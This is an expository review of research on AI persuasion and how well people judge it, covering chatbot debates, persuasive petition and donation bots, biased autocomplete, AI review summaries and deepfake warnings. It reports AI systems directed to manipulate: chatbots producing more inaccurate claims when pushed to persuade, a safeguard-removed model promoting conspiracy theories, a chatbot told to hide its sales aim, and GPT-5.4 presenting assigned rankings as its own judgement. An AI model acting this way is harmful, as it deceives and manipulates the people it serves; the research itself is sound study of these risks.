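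People's memory of their earlier attitudes and their sense of immunity to persuasion seem to be partly separate. The students in the gun study also answered the traditional question of how much the message would influence them and others. They rated its influence on themselves at 2.77 out of 7 and on their classmates at 3.83, the usual gap. But students who reported a wide gap on this question were no more likely to show one in their recalled and current attitudes (the correlation was −.06). The two gaps correlated at .40 in the study of the pro-fossil-fuel message and at .05 in the study of the climate warning. Surveys about deepfakes and chatbots nearly always use the traditional question, so the error in these experiments may not be the one that produces the gap in surveys.

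The evidence that people misjudged themselves is only as firm as the difference between their recalled and earlier attitudes. That difference is clear in the gun study, where the same students reported both, and in the Diana study (t = 4.52). The evidence from the two fossil-fuel studies is weaker. Readers of the pro-fossil-fuel message recalled attitudes 0.33 points above the control group's, but the p-value was .07 even on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. For the climate warning, recalled attitudes did not differ significantly from the control group's.

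Douglas and Sutton nevertheless reported significant underrating in both fossil-fuel studies, probably because their tests treated the measured change as an exact figure, although it came from two small groups and had its own margin of error. In the Diana study, the published test result (t = 13.52) can be reproduced from the perceived change and its spread alone, so the test ignored any uncertainty in the measured change of 0.93. Two of the four experiments therefore show convincingly that people underrate themselves, and the other two point the same way without establishing it.

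In the gun study and the pro-fossil-fuel study, the gap between the change people saw in themselves and the change they saw in others was also significant only on a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test would give p-values of about .06 and .08. That is a small worry, because many other studies have found such a gap.

### Whether people are right about others

The evidence that people judge others accurately is weaker, because it depends on not finding a difference, and small samples often miss real differences. In the Diana study, a rough calculation from the averages and spreads gives a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way for the estimate of others. The students could have underrated their classmates' change by as much as 0.6 points or overrated it by as much as 0.2. In the gun study, the students' answers about their classmates' current views were inconsistent from one statement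 to the next (a reliability of .50, where researchers usually want at least .70), which makes errors harder to detect.

In the first session of the gun study, the students put their classmates at 3.75, and after the article they put them at 3.79. Those estimates differ by only 0.04 points, while the real change was 0.45. The figure of 0.33 appears only because, in the second session, the students estimated that their classmates had started at 3.46. The same kind of faulty memory that hid the students' own change may have produced the apparent change in their classmates.

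The students were also wrong about where their classmates stood. They thought the class average before the article was 3.75 on a seven-point scale, but it was 2.67. In all three of their 2004 studies, Douglas and Sutton found that people thought others held less desirable opinions than they really did. So even if people estimate fairly well how much a message changes others' opinions, they can still be wrong about what those opinions are afterward.

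All four messages changed attitudes, which limits the test of accuracy. People cannot observe other people's attitudes changing, so they probably assume that a persuasive article moves readers somewhat. That assumption is roughly right when the article does, but it will make people overrate the influence of a message that has no effect. Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment would be a good test case, since the chatbot's quiet arguments hardly changed anyone. People who heard about such a chatbot might well assume that it had swayed the other users. In the four experiments, the perceived change in others rose with the actual change, which hints that people can tell a stronger message from a weaker one, but this evidence is only four averages on three topics.

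The "others" were always people like the participants. Students can easily imagine their classmates and guess how they would react from their own reactions. Political surveys ask about the average citizen or the general public, and Cohen and colleagues found that ratings of influence rise as the others become more distant. Those ratings cannot all be accurate unless distant people really are easier to persuade. In the gun study, students gave the general public almost the same rating as their classmates (3.98 against 3.83), though Douglas and Sutton note that it was early in the semester and the class had not yet had time to become a group. None of these experiments measured how much the message persuaded the public, so they don't show whether people judge strangers accurately.

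Three of the four samples were students. The friends and relatives in the climate study, whose median age was about 34, showed a similar pattern. But Douglas and Sutton doubted that participants had any clear idea of such a mixed group. Many participants' answers were also already near the top of the scale, so they had little room to change.

### When people misjudge both

Later research on opinion polls found that people underrated how much their own views had changed and overrated how much other people's had. In *Perceived Versus Actual Polling Effects* (2018), 308 people rated political candidates before and after seeing a poll result, and said how much they thought their ratings had changed. Patrick Meirick, a communication researcher, summarises the findings in *Another Point of View*, a set of essays on the third-person effect. Whether people had moved towards the poll's leader or the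 underdog, they thought others had moved further in the same direction. Others had actually moved less than the people making the estimates.

Meirick's explanation is false consensus, the tendency to assume that others react as we do. This could explain why participants in Douglas and Sutton's study judged their classmates accurately. When a message moves nearly everyone the same way, people who assume others share their reaction will get the direction of the change right and may come close on its size. When a message moves some people one way and some the other, as a poll can, the same assumption leads each side to misjudge the other. Political arguments from a chatbot might divide people this way, because supporters and opponents start with different views.

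People's error about themselves also seems to depend on whether the message goes against their existing views. *Why Do People Underestimate Polling Effects?*, by Heo, Moon and colleagues, reports two panel surveys with 1,001 people in total. In both, as predicted, people underrated a poll's influence on them when it had weakened their existing attitude but not when it had reinforced it. This held for people who moved towards the leader and for those who moved towards the underdog.

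The four experiments by Douglas and Sutton fit the same idea. Before reading, participants mostly disagreed with the messages about guns, fossil fuels and Diana but mostly agreed with the climate warning, which produced the smallest error in judging themselves. This is only suggestive, because the participants and topics also differed between experiments. If the idea is right, people will be worse at recognising a chatbot's influence when it has talked them out of a view than when it has strengthened one they already held.

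### What a test with AI would need

None of these experiments used an AI-written message or a conversation with an AI. Chen and Chiu did use AI-written health messages, but they used the traditional method of asking participants to rate the influence on themselves and on the public, which cannot separate the three parts of the gap.

Researchers who run chatbot experiments already have most of the data they need to tell whether people overrate others or underrate themselves. Lin and colleagues, for example, recorded people's support for a candidate before and after the conversation. Afterwards, a researcher could also ask participants what answer they had given at the start, and how far they thought the other participants had moved on the same 0 to 100 scale. Because the "others" would be the sample itself, there would be no true difference between self and others on average. The researcher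 could then measure how much of the perceived difference came from overrating others and how much from underrating oneself.

Two additions would address the weaknesses of the earlier work. A control group that talks to the chatbot about something unrelated would show how much people misremember an attitude that nobody has tried to change. Some participants should also talk to a chatbot that barely persuades anyone. Otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether people judge others accurately or just assume that others give in.

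## How strongly AI persuades, and how well people predict persuasion

Many recent experiments have measured how much AI persuades people, mostly using the same procedure. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, have a short text conversation with a chatbot that argues for it, and then rate their agreement again. A control group chats about something neutral. People's predictions can be checked against the measured effects.

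### What one conversation does

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. Almost 77,000 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, ranging from very small ones to GPT-4.5, then among the most advanced. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side. People who had initially disagreed with that side moved 15.2 points. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more.

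Chatbots moved American voters less than Canadian and Polish voters. In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, the same researchers randomly assigned voters to chatbots arguing for one of the two main candidates, and opposition voters moved by about 10 points. Americans had probably heard so much about Trump and Harris that one more conversation could add little, though the experiments didn't test that explanation. Chatbots still influenced voters more than traditional political advertising does, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

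AI's persuasive effects partly fade within weeks. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. The peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a third remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot arguing for immigrants' access to college support kept a little over half of its effect after five weeks. The accuracy of a guess about AI's influence therefore depends partly on when researchers measure that influence.

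### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied how they built and instructed the models. The table shows how many points each change added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Added points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's main training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| A second program that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
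| The same program with commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

Personalisation, which many people have worried about since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, was the least effective way to increase persuasion. Giving a model a participant's age, politics and reasons for holding their view never added more than one point.

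The program that picks replies predicts how far each of at least 12 candidate replies would change the person's mind. With its help, a small free model, Llama 3.1 8B, persuaded people at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group could therefore run a persuasive chatbot without a leading company's best model.

The instruction to use facts worked better than seven other approaches. Some techniques that have worked well for human campaigners did worse than a simple instruction to be persuasive, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length and exchanges personal stories. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion.

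About 81% of those claims passed a fact check, but the most persuasive combinations were also the least accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that a chatbot that combined all of these methods would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and initial opponents' views by 26.1. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average chatbot in the experiments.

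When the researchers told a model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive, so the falsehoods look like a side effect. David Rand, a co-author, suspects that a chatbot pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026).

### AI against expert persuaders

People who say a chatbot could never persuade them may be imagining one less skilled than a good human debater. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. People in the UK discussed a policy by text with a partner, without being told whether it was a human or an AI. The table shows how much each kind of partner changed their views, compared with a control group.

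| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The experimenters tried to give the humans a strong chance against the AI. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and earned bonuses for doing well against the AI. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by 1 point, which could be due to chance.

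The AI's advantage came from writing longer messages faster. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters.

Five to ten months later, most of the advantage had disappeared. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the humans.

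Chen and colleagues had earlier found no such advantage. Their chatbots persuaded people about as well as a three-minute video of a teacher, and no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The researchers used earlier models and told them to build rapport and share vulnerability, an approach closer to the deep canvassing that worked poorly for Hackenburg and colleagues. Their results may therefore reflect the instructions more than what chatbots can do. They also found that a chatbot persuaded equally well whether it introduced itself as a human or an AI, so knowing that you are talking to a machine seems to offer little protection.

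### Opinions and actions

A chatbot can persuade people to act without changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 UK adults talk to a chatbot for about seven minutes on average. The chatbot urged some of them to sign a real petition on subjects such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign, they had to give their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second.

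The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was .05, and across the eight in the second it was .18. With so few versions, these correlations alone don't rule out a fairly strong link. A rough calculation gives a range of about −.5 to .5 for the first and −.6 to .8 for the second.

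Other results are stronger evidence that AI's effects on opinions and on signing differ. Instructing the AI to use facts was among the most effective ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight instructions for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already did.

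A supporter who signed after the conversation could truthfully say that the chatbot had not changed their mind. A survey question about AI's influence on opinions would miss this person, as would an experiment that measured only attitudes.

AI persuasion also increased donations. In the comparison with expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they found no remaining effect from either. These were small sums, and a petition takes little effort, so the results may not extend to a large donation or a vote.

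### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

GPT-4o was about as persuasive when it argued for conspiracy theories as when it argued against them in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Nearly 4,000 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued either for it or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could be chance. The ordinary GPT-4o, with safeguards, had similar effects.

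Truth did have some advantages. The chatbot moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against the theory, but only 7% when it argued for it. When the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of the theories dropped to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at about 11. A later conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level.

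Results also differed by model in the last experiment. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief in the theories when instructed to, but GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

The study had no control group, because earlier work had found almost no change in people who chatted about something unrelated. Its participants were undecided and could move in either direction, so the results are weak evidence of how firm believers or sceptics would respond.

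Costello and colleagues also examined who is most easily persuaded. Belief after conversations for and against a theory differed by 17.5 points among the quarter of people who were hardest to persuade and by 39.1 points among the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI were persuaded more, and frequent users of AI were persuaded less. Age and political identification made no reliable difference. These results give some support to frequent users who claim to be harder to persuade than average, but not to claims of immunity, since even the hardest quarter moved a good deal.

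### Deepfakes

No comparable figure exists for deepfakes, because the studies that Ching and colleagues reviewed measured too many different effects on beliefs, memory and behaviour to combine into a single number. The few that compared deepfakes with other misinformation disagreed, so it is unclear whether people who believe deepfakes are unusually persuasive are right.

### From paid conversations to everyday life

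Nearly all these participants were paid to talk to a chatbot. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven. However, they had already agreed to take part in a study. Outside a study, a persuader must first get people to start a conversation.

Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot about immigration through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and got 55 conversations from $199.74 of advertising. When they offered $1 for a conversation, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, or under 1%, sent the chatbot at least two messages.

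From this they worked out what it costs to win one supporter:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who change their minds

They assumed that a conversation persuades 5 people in 100, the lasting effect in their experiment. Recruiting someone through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, cost about $2.39, which works out to $48 per voter persuaded. Recruiting unpaid participants through a Meta advertisement raised this to $74. They estimated $100 per voter persuaded for a video advertisement on YouTube.

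The comparison with YouTube depends heavily on how much of a video's effect in an experiment would survive as a YouTube advertisement. Chen and colleagues asked 12 specialists to estimate this. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, and did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. With the median answer, the video would cost about $7 per voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost about $340 per voter on Prolific. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's real-world effect. Their point about scale is firmer. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the US, so a campaign that reached them all would gain about 5,500 votes.

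In an eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, a stealthy chatbot had only about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. The difficulty of getting people's attention explains only part of this gap. About half of the people assigned to the chatbot met its arguments because of that assignment, and the estimated effect on them was twice the average for everyone assigned to it, but still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The remaining fivefold difference has some other cause.

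The likely cause is that the stealthy messages were short and irrelevant. In a typical conversation where the subject came up, the chatbot wrote 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who had more of these conversations did not change their views more than people who had fewer.

Velez and colleagues may have overstated the effect in everyday use, because they paid participants to use the chatbot and picked a topic on which few people have firm views. But they also deliberately made the chatbot restrained, and a company that didn't mind users noticing its attempts to persuade them could push harder.

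### Predicting which messages work

*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) compared the measured effects of 172 written political messages with predictions by members of the public and by political practitioners, whose job is persuasion. Both groups did barely better than chance, and the practitioners did no better than the public, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*.

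People may still have some idea of what persuades, despite this result. If most of the messages had similar effects, their measured order would be partly luck, and nobody could predict it well. The practitioners might still have known roughly how much a typical message persuades people, even if they couldn't pick the best one.

*Politicizing mask-wearing* tested how well people predict persuasion. In it, 1,034 academics, behaviour-change specialists and laypeople predicted how seven messages about wearing masks would affect Republicans and Democrats. Their predictions correlated with the results, and the academics and specialists were more accurate than the laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects. They overestimated most for Democrats, whom the messages hardly affected. People would make this error if they simply assumed that persuasive messages work.

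Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for assessing the political persuasion risk of o1, a model released in 2024, mainly by raters' impressions of how persuasive its messages were. They cite research finding that such impressions rarely match a message's actual effect.

### Predictions about AI

No published study appears to have asked the public how much a chatbot would persuade people and compared their predictions with the measured effect. The nearest test, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), used experts and concerned advice. It examined the worry that chatbots flatter users and so push them further in the direction they already lean.

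In one study, 1,500 people each faced ten decisions, drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, some then talked to a chatbot, and everybody made a final choice. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for users' leanings than against them. But users who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had started on opposite sides and not used it.

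Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers in the social and computer sciences to predict the effect. Of these, 82.3% expected the chatbot to drive people apart, and only 10% expected it to bring them together by as much as it did. Senior researchers predicted no more accurately than junior ones, and computer scientists no more accurately than economists. Even a version of the chatbot told to flatter more did not push people further apart than having no chatbot.

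The experts were wrong about the direction of the effect, so a difference in scales cannot explain their error. They seem to have based their predictions on the chatbot's manner and overlooked the useful information it also gave. However, this chatbot had no instructions to persuade anyone, so the question is narrower than persuasion in general.

Researchers who run persuasion experiments have also misjudged the outcome. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) predicted that labelling products as sponsored would make people less likely to choose the ones a chatbot was promoting. With the labels, the share who chose a promoted product fell from about 61% to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its aim cut the share to 40.7%.

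Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone assigned to their stealthy chatbot to encounter its arguments at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to each user's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study. They had overestimated how often the chatbot's arguments would come up, even though they had designed it, chosen a topic that touches on work and money, and tested their instructions in advance.

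The specialists whom Chen and colleagues consulted may have done better. Their median estimate was that 14% of an effect measured in an experiment would remain outside it. In Velez and colleagues' study, the stealthy chatbot had about 9% of the effect of the open conversation. The two figures may be close by coincidence, because the specialists were predicting the effect of YouTube advertisements. Their estimates also ranged from 1% to 60%, so consulting only one of them could have been misleading.

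A cautious guess from these results is that people who think of a chatbot as a talking advertisement underestimate how much ten minutes of open argument can persuade, because advertisements persuade so little. They probably overestimate chatbots' effect on the whole population if they assume that everyone has such conversations, since few people do. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, Claude's developer, showing that only about one in 200 American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in one week of late September 2026, before the US midterm elections. The same person could make both mistakes, and asking people only whether "AI can change people's opinions" would not reveal either one.

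## Whether people notice when AI has influenced them

People can also misjudge an AI's influence after it has happened. Several experiments have measured how much an AI influenced people and then asked them whether they thought it had influenced them.

### Autocomplete that takes a side

Many email programs and word processors suggest how to finish a sentence. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early test of whether such suggestions affect opinions. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose AI assistant favoured one side were twice as likely as people writing alone to argue for that side, and more likely to say they agreed with it.

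Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues followed this up with experiments on 2,582 participants in a 2026 *Science Advances* paper. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 as they typed, each about 24 words long and slanted in favour of testing, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinion on testing, with unrelated questions mixed in to disguise the purpose.

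On a scale of 1 to 5, people who wrote with the suggestions held opinions nearly half a point closer to the AI's side than people who wrote alone. That equals about 12 points on a scale of 0 to 100, roughly the shift that a conversation with a persuasive chatbot produces. The suggestions also moved people more than the list did. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of writers who accepted none of the suggested words.

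In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote essays on the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned left or right depending on the topic. Writers given these suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's, while the control group's opinions did not change.

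Most of the people who saw the biased AI auto-complete suggestions completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. About three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

It is unclear exactly how many of the writers who denied being influenced were wrong, because some may not have changed their opinions. A writer who had always favoured testing, for example, would end up close to the AI's view and could honestly say that it had changed nothing. Only the second experiment recorded people's earlier opinions, which are needed to identify the mistaken deniers. Still, many of the deniers must have been wrong unless nearly all the writers who changed their opinions were among the minority who admitted some influence.

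Calling the AI "balanced" is more plainly an error, because the researchers had instructed it to favour one side. People seem to judge an AI's fairness partly by whether they agree with it. The Transmitter reports that people often described flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the chatbots only repeated the users' views.

People can also overestimate how much an AI influenced them. In the experiment in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants discussed a topic with an AI that argued for or against it. According to the summary by Rahman, Cowan and Desai in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants found the AI most persuasive when it shared their opinion, which was when it changed their opinion least. People who already agree with an AI can't move much closer to its view. Participants may also have used "persuasive"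 to mean that the AI argued well, rather than that it changed their minds.

### AI summaries beside customer reviews

Online shops and search engines increasingly show AI summaries above the material they summarise. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) compared search pages with and without such a summary in an experiment with 2,004 people. The summaries moved readers' attitudes on debated health issues by about a quarter of a standard deviation. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined whether shoppers notice this kind of influence.

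They asked 278 Americans to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first saw the product's description from Amazon. They then saw either an AI summary of its reviews or four customer reviews, and finally whichever of the two they had not yet seen. The researchers rewrote Amazon's real summaries so that each had a positive and a negative version, and the summary sometimes contradicted the reviews. After each step, participants rated the product and their likelihood of buying it from 1 to 5. The influence of each source was the change in the rating right after it appeared:

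influence of a source = rating just after it − rating just before it

For each product, participants also ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how much each had helped them decide. They ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, although by the researchers' measure it had influenced them more in about 27% to 28%. The rankings matched the measured influence about two-thirds of the time. Participants overrated the reviews in about 28% of cases and the summary in about 5%.

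These figures are not quite consistent. If participants ranked the summary as more influential in 15.6% of cases and were wrong in about 5%, they were right in about 10%. With the 28% in which they overlooked its greater influence, the summary should have been more influential in about 38% of cases, unless many cases were ties. The exact ratio is uncertain, but participants clearly underrated the summaries more often than they overrated them.

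One reason is that participants ranked the reviews first almost by default, and one wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Anyone who always ranks reviews first can be wrong only by ranking them too high. Some rankings therefore probably reflected a general opinion of AI rather than a memory of what had changed the participant's mind. Still, participants had some awareness of what influenced them, because those who ranked a source higher had, on average, changed their minds somewhat more in response to it (the correlations were a little over .2 for both sources).

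The measure of influence can also understate the effect of the reviews. Suppose a negative summary lowers a shopper's rating from 4 to 2, and four angry reviews then leave it at 2. The measure attributes the two-point drop to the summary and nothing to the reviews, even if the shopper would have returned to 4 without the reviews' confirmation. A shopper who then ranks the reviews as more helpful isn't clearly mistaken. The researchers also had not planned this comparison in advance.

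### Advice that fits the listener

Rahman and colleagues found more awareness of AI influence. They asked 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market to rank three real but unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. The researchers chose the companies so that any order was defensible. Participants then discussed their rankings with GPT-5.4, which argued for an order the researchers had assigned it in advance, and ranked the companies again.

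The AI used the same facts about the companies for everyone, but for half the participants it tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, income, household and values. In that half, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Seven ratings of the AI, including its trustworthiness, intelligence, likeability and how right its advice was, did not detectably differ between the two groups. A company that monitored only its users' opinions of the AI would therefore have missed the difference in how many people changed their ranking.

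However, participants who received personalised arguments reported that the AI had influenced their decision more than the others did (an average of 5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46). Less experienced investors also reported more influence than experienced ones (5.14 against 4.29) and changed their ranking more often (52.0% against 38.6%), though the second difference may be due to chance, given how many outcomes the researchers tested.

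Participants' sense of influence was still only a rough guide to how far they had moved. Those who initially disagreed most with the AI moved much further towards it, partly because they had more room to move. But they reported only slightly more influence than the others, a difference that could be due to chance, and they considered its advice less correct. Participants may have based their ratings partly on what they noticed about the AI instead of on changes they noticed in themselves. They could easily tell that it was using facts about their lives, and may have concluded that it must be influencing them.

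The study's design may explain why these investors admitted more influence than the essay writers. During the conversation, investors saw their first ranking beside the AI's, and they ranked the companies again a few minutes later, so anyone who had swapped two companies could see the change. In the first autocomplete experiment, participants had not stated an opinion beforehand, and in the second they had done so weeks earlier. Douglas and Sutton's participants misjudged their own change mainly because they misremembered their earlier views, and a written record prevents that mistake. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete research, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help.

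### Knowing the source does not cancel its effect

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected people to resist the autocomplete if they knew it was biased. In their second experiment, they warned some writers about the bias before the task and told others afterwards. Neither group's views shifted less than those of writers who were never told.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policies moved readers' views by 9.74 points on average. Readers saw a label attributing the message to an AI, a label attributing it to a human, or no label. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far readers' views moved, how accurate they found the message or whether they intended to share it.

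Warnings have worked better for deepfakes. In their second experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky showed people the deepfake of John Carter admitting to a bribe. Viewers received no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that the video was a deepfake. The third experiment used the deepfake of the vegan influencer. The table gives the share of viewers who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

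| What viewers saw | Official and the bribe | Vegan influencer |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, general reminder | 62.5% | – |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Film with the confession drowned out | 10.4% | – |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the share by 76 percentage points over the film with no audible confession. The specific warning removed 39 of those points, about half. The general reminder reduced guilty verdicts without making viewers more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that such reminders make people distrust video in general, and advise against using them.

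As in the first experiment, about half of the warned viewers who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to reach a guilty verdict (21 of 47 in the second experiment and 15 of 30 in the third). Unlike the essay writers, these viewers knew that the video had influenced them and gave it as their reason.

Clark and Lewandowsky also cite research in which warnings did not significantly change the effect of political messages tailored to the reader, or how closely people followed a language model's moral advice. Rahman and colleagues describe a study in which participants doubted some of the claims in deceptive AI arguments but were still swayed by the arguments as a whole.

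### When changing one's mind is not a mistake

A person who changes their mind because of a good argument has been influenced without making an error. They might say that the facts convinced them and the AI did not. This is a reasonable account of why they hold the new view, but a poor account of what caused the change if they would never have seen those facts without the AI. A survey question about whether AI "influenced" them doesn't distinguish between their reasons for the view and the cause of the change.

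The failure of AI labels to make written arguments less persuasive is less worrying than the partial failure of warnings on deepfakes. An argument about a tax is equally good whether a person or a program wrote it, so readers who believed the label and were persuaded anyway were not necessarily careless. But a video of a confession is evidence only if the person actually confessed, so viewers who know it is fake and still use it to judge that person's guilt are making a mistake.

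The autocomplete suggestions are a harder case. Their arguments may have been sound, but they all favored one side. A writer who mistakes them for a fair sample of the arguments will shift their opinion too far, even though their reasoning is sensible. A writer warned that the AI is biased should ask what it left out, but the evidence suggests that few people did this successfully.

The comparison with a list of arguments is another reason to doubt that the whole shift was reasonable. People who read the AI's arguments for testing as a list before writing changed their views less than people who received suggestions while writing, so something about the writing process must have caused the additional shift. Williams-Ceci says the experiments could not identify the cause but mentions several possibilities. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have just written, infer their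 opinion from it, or find one side's points easier to recall. None of these is a good reason to change one's view of the death penalty. People may also have paid more attention to suggestions that appeared as they typed than to a list, which would be a more innocent explanation.

The ranking had no right answer, so nobody can say that investors who changed theirs chose badly. Connecting a company's risks to a person's income might even help them see what matters in their own case. But GPT-5.4 argued for each of the six possible orders equally often, whatever the investor's circumstances, and would have used the same job and household to defend the opposite order. An investor who knew this could still learn from its arguments, but would have no reason to give weight to its conclusion. The AI presented the ranking as its own judgement, and the researchers revealed the arrangement only at the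 end. If the investors made a mistake, it was trusting an adviser that had misled them about where its opinion came from.

### What makes people take their own vulnerability seriously

In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) trained people to resist deceptive advertising by checking whether the authority in an advertisement was a genuine expert on the product or merely dressed up as one. After the training, advertisements with false experts became less persuasive, and those with genuine experts became more so. The participants had learned to tell the two apart rather than to be suspicious of everything.

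Their third study tested whether people first need to accept that they can be fooled. Participants who judged an advertisement and then learned that they had found a fake expert convincing resisted deceptive advertisements best. Simply telling people that everybody is vulnerable worked less well, presumably because those who think they are an exception can agree and carry on as before. The warnings about biased autocomplete resemble that statement because they told writers about the AI but did not show them that their own opinions had changed.

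In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and learn which answers human raters prefer. They also see how a model can pick up stereotypes and use emotional appeals. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money from them for no particular cause, and the third recommended hotels and promoted some as "featured". People who had played LLMimic had 42% lower odds of paying or choosing a promoted hotel. For example, if a third of people who hadn't played did so, between a fifth and a quarter of those who had played would.

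The result was barely statistically significant (p = .045), and the researchers tested people straight after the lesson. Participants also knew that they wouldn't lose real money. The training reduced persuasion by the charity as well as by the swindler, so it may have taught people to resist persuasion in general more than to judge it. But there are some signs that it also improved their judgement. Trained participants rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than untrained ones did, and those who paid gave more to the charity and less to the swindler.

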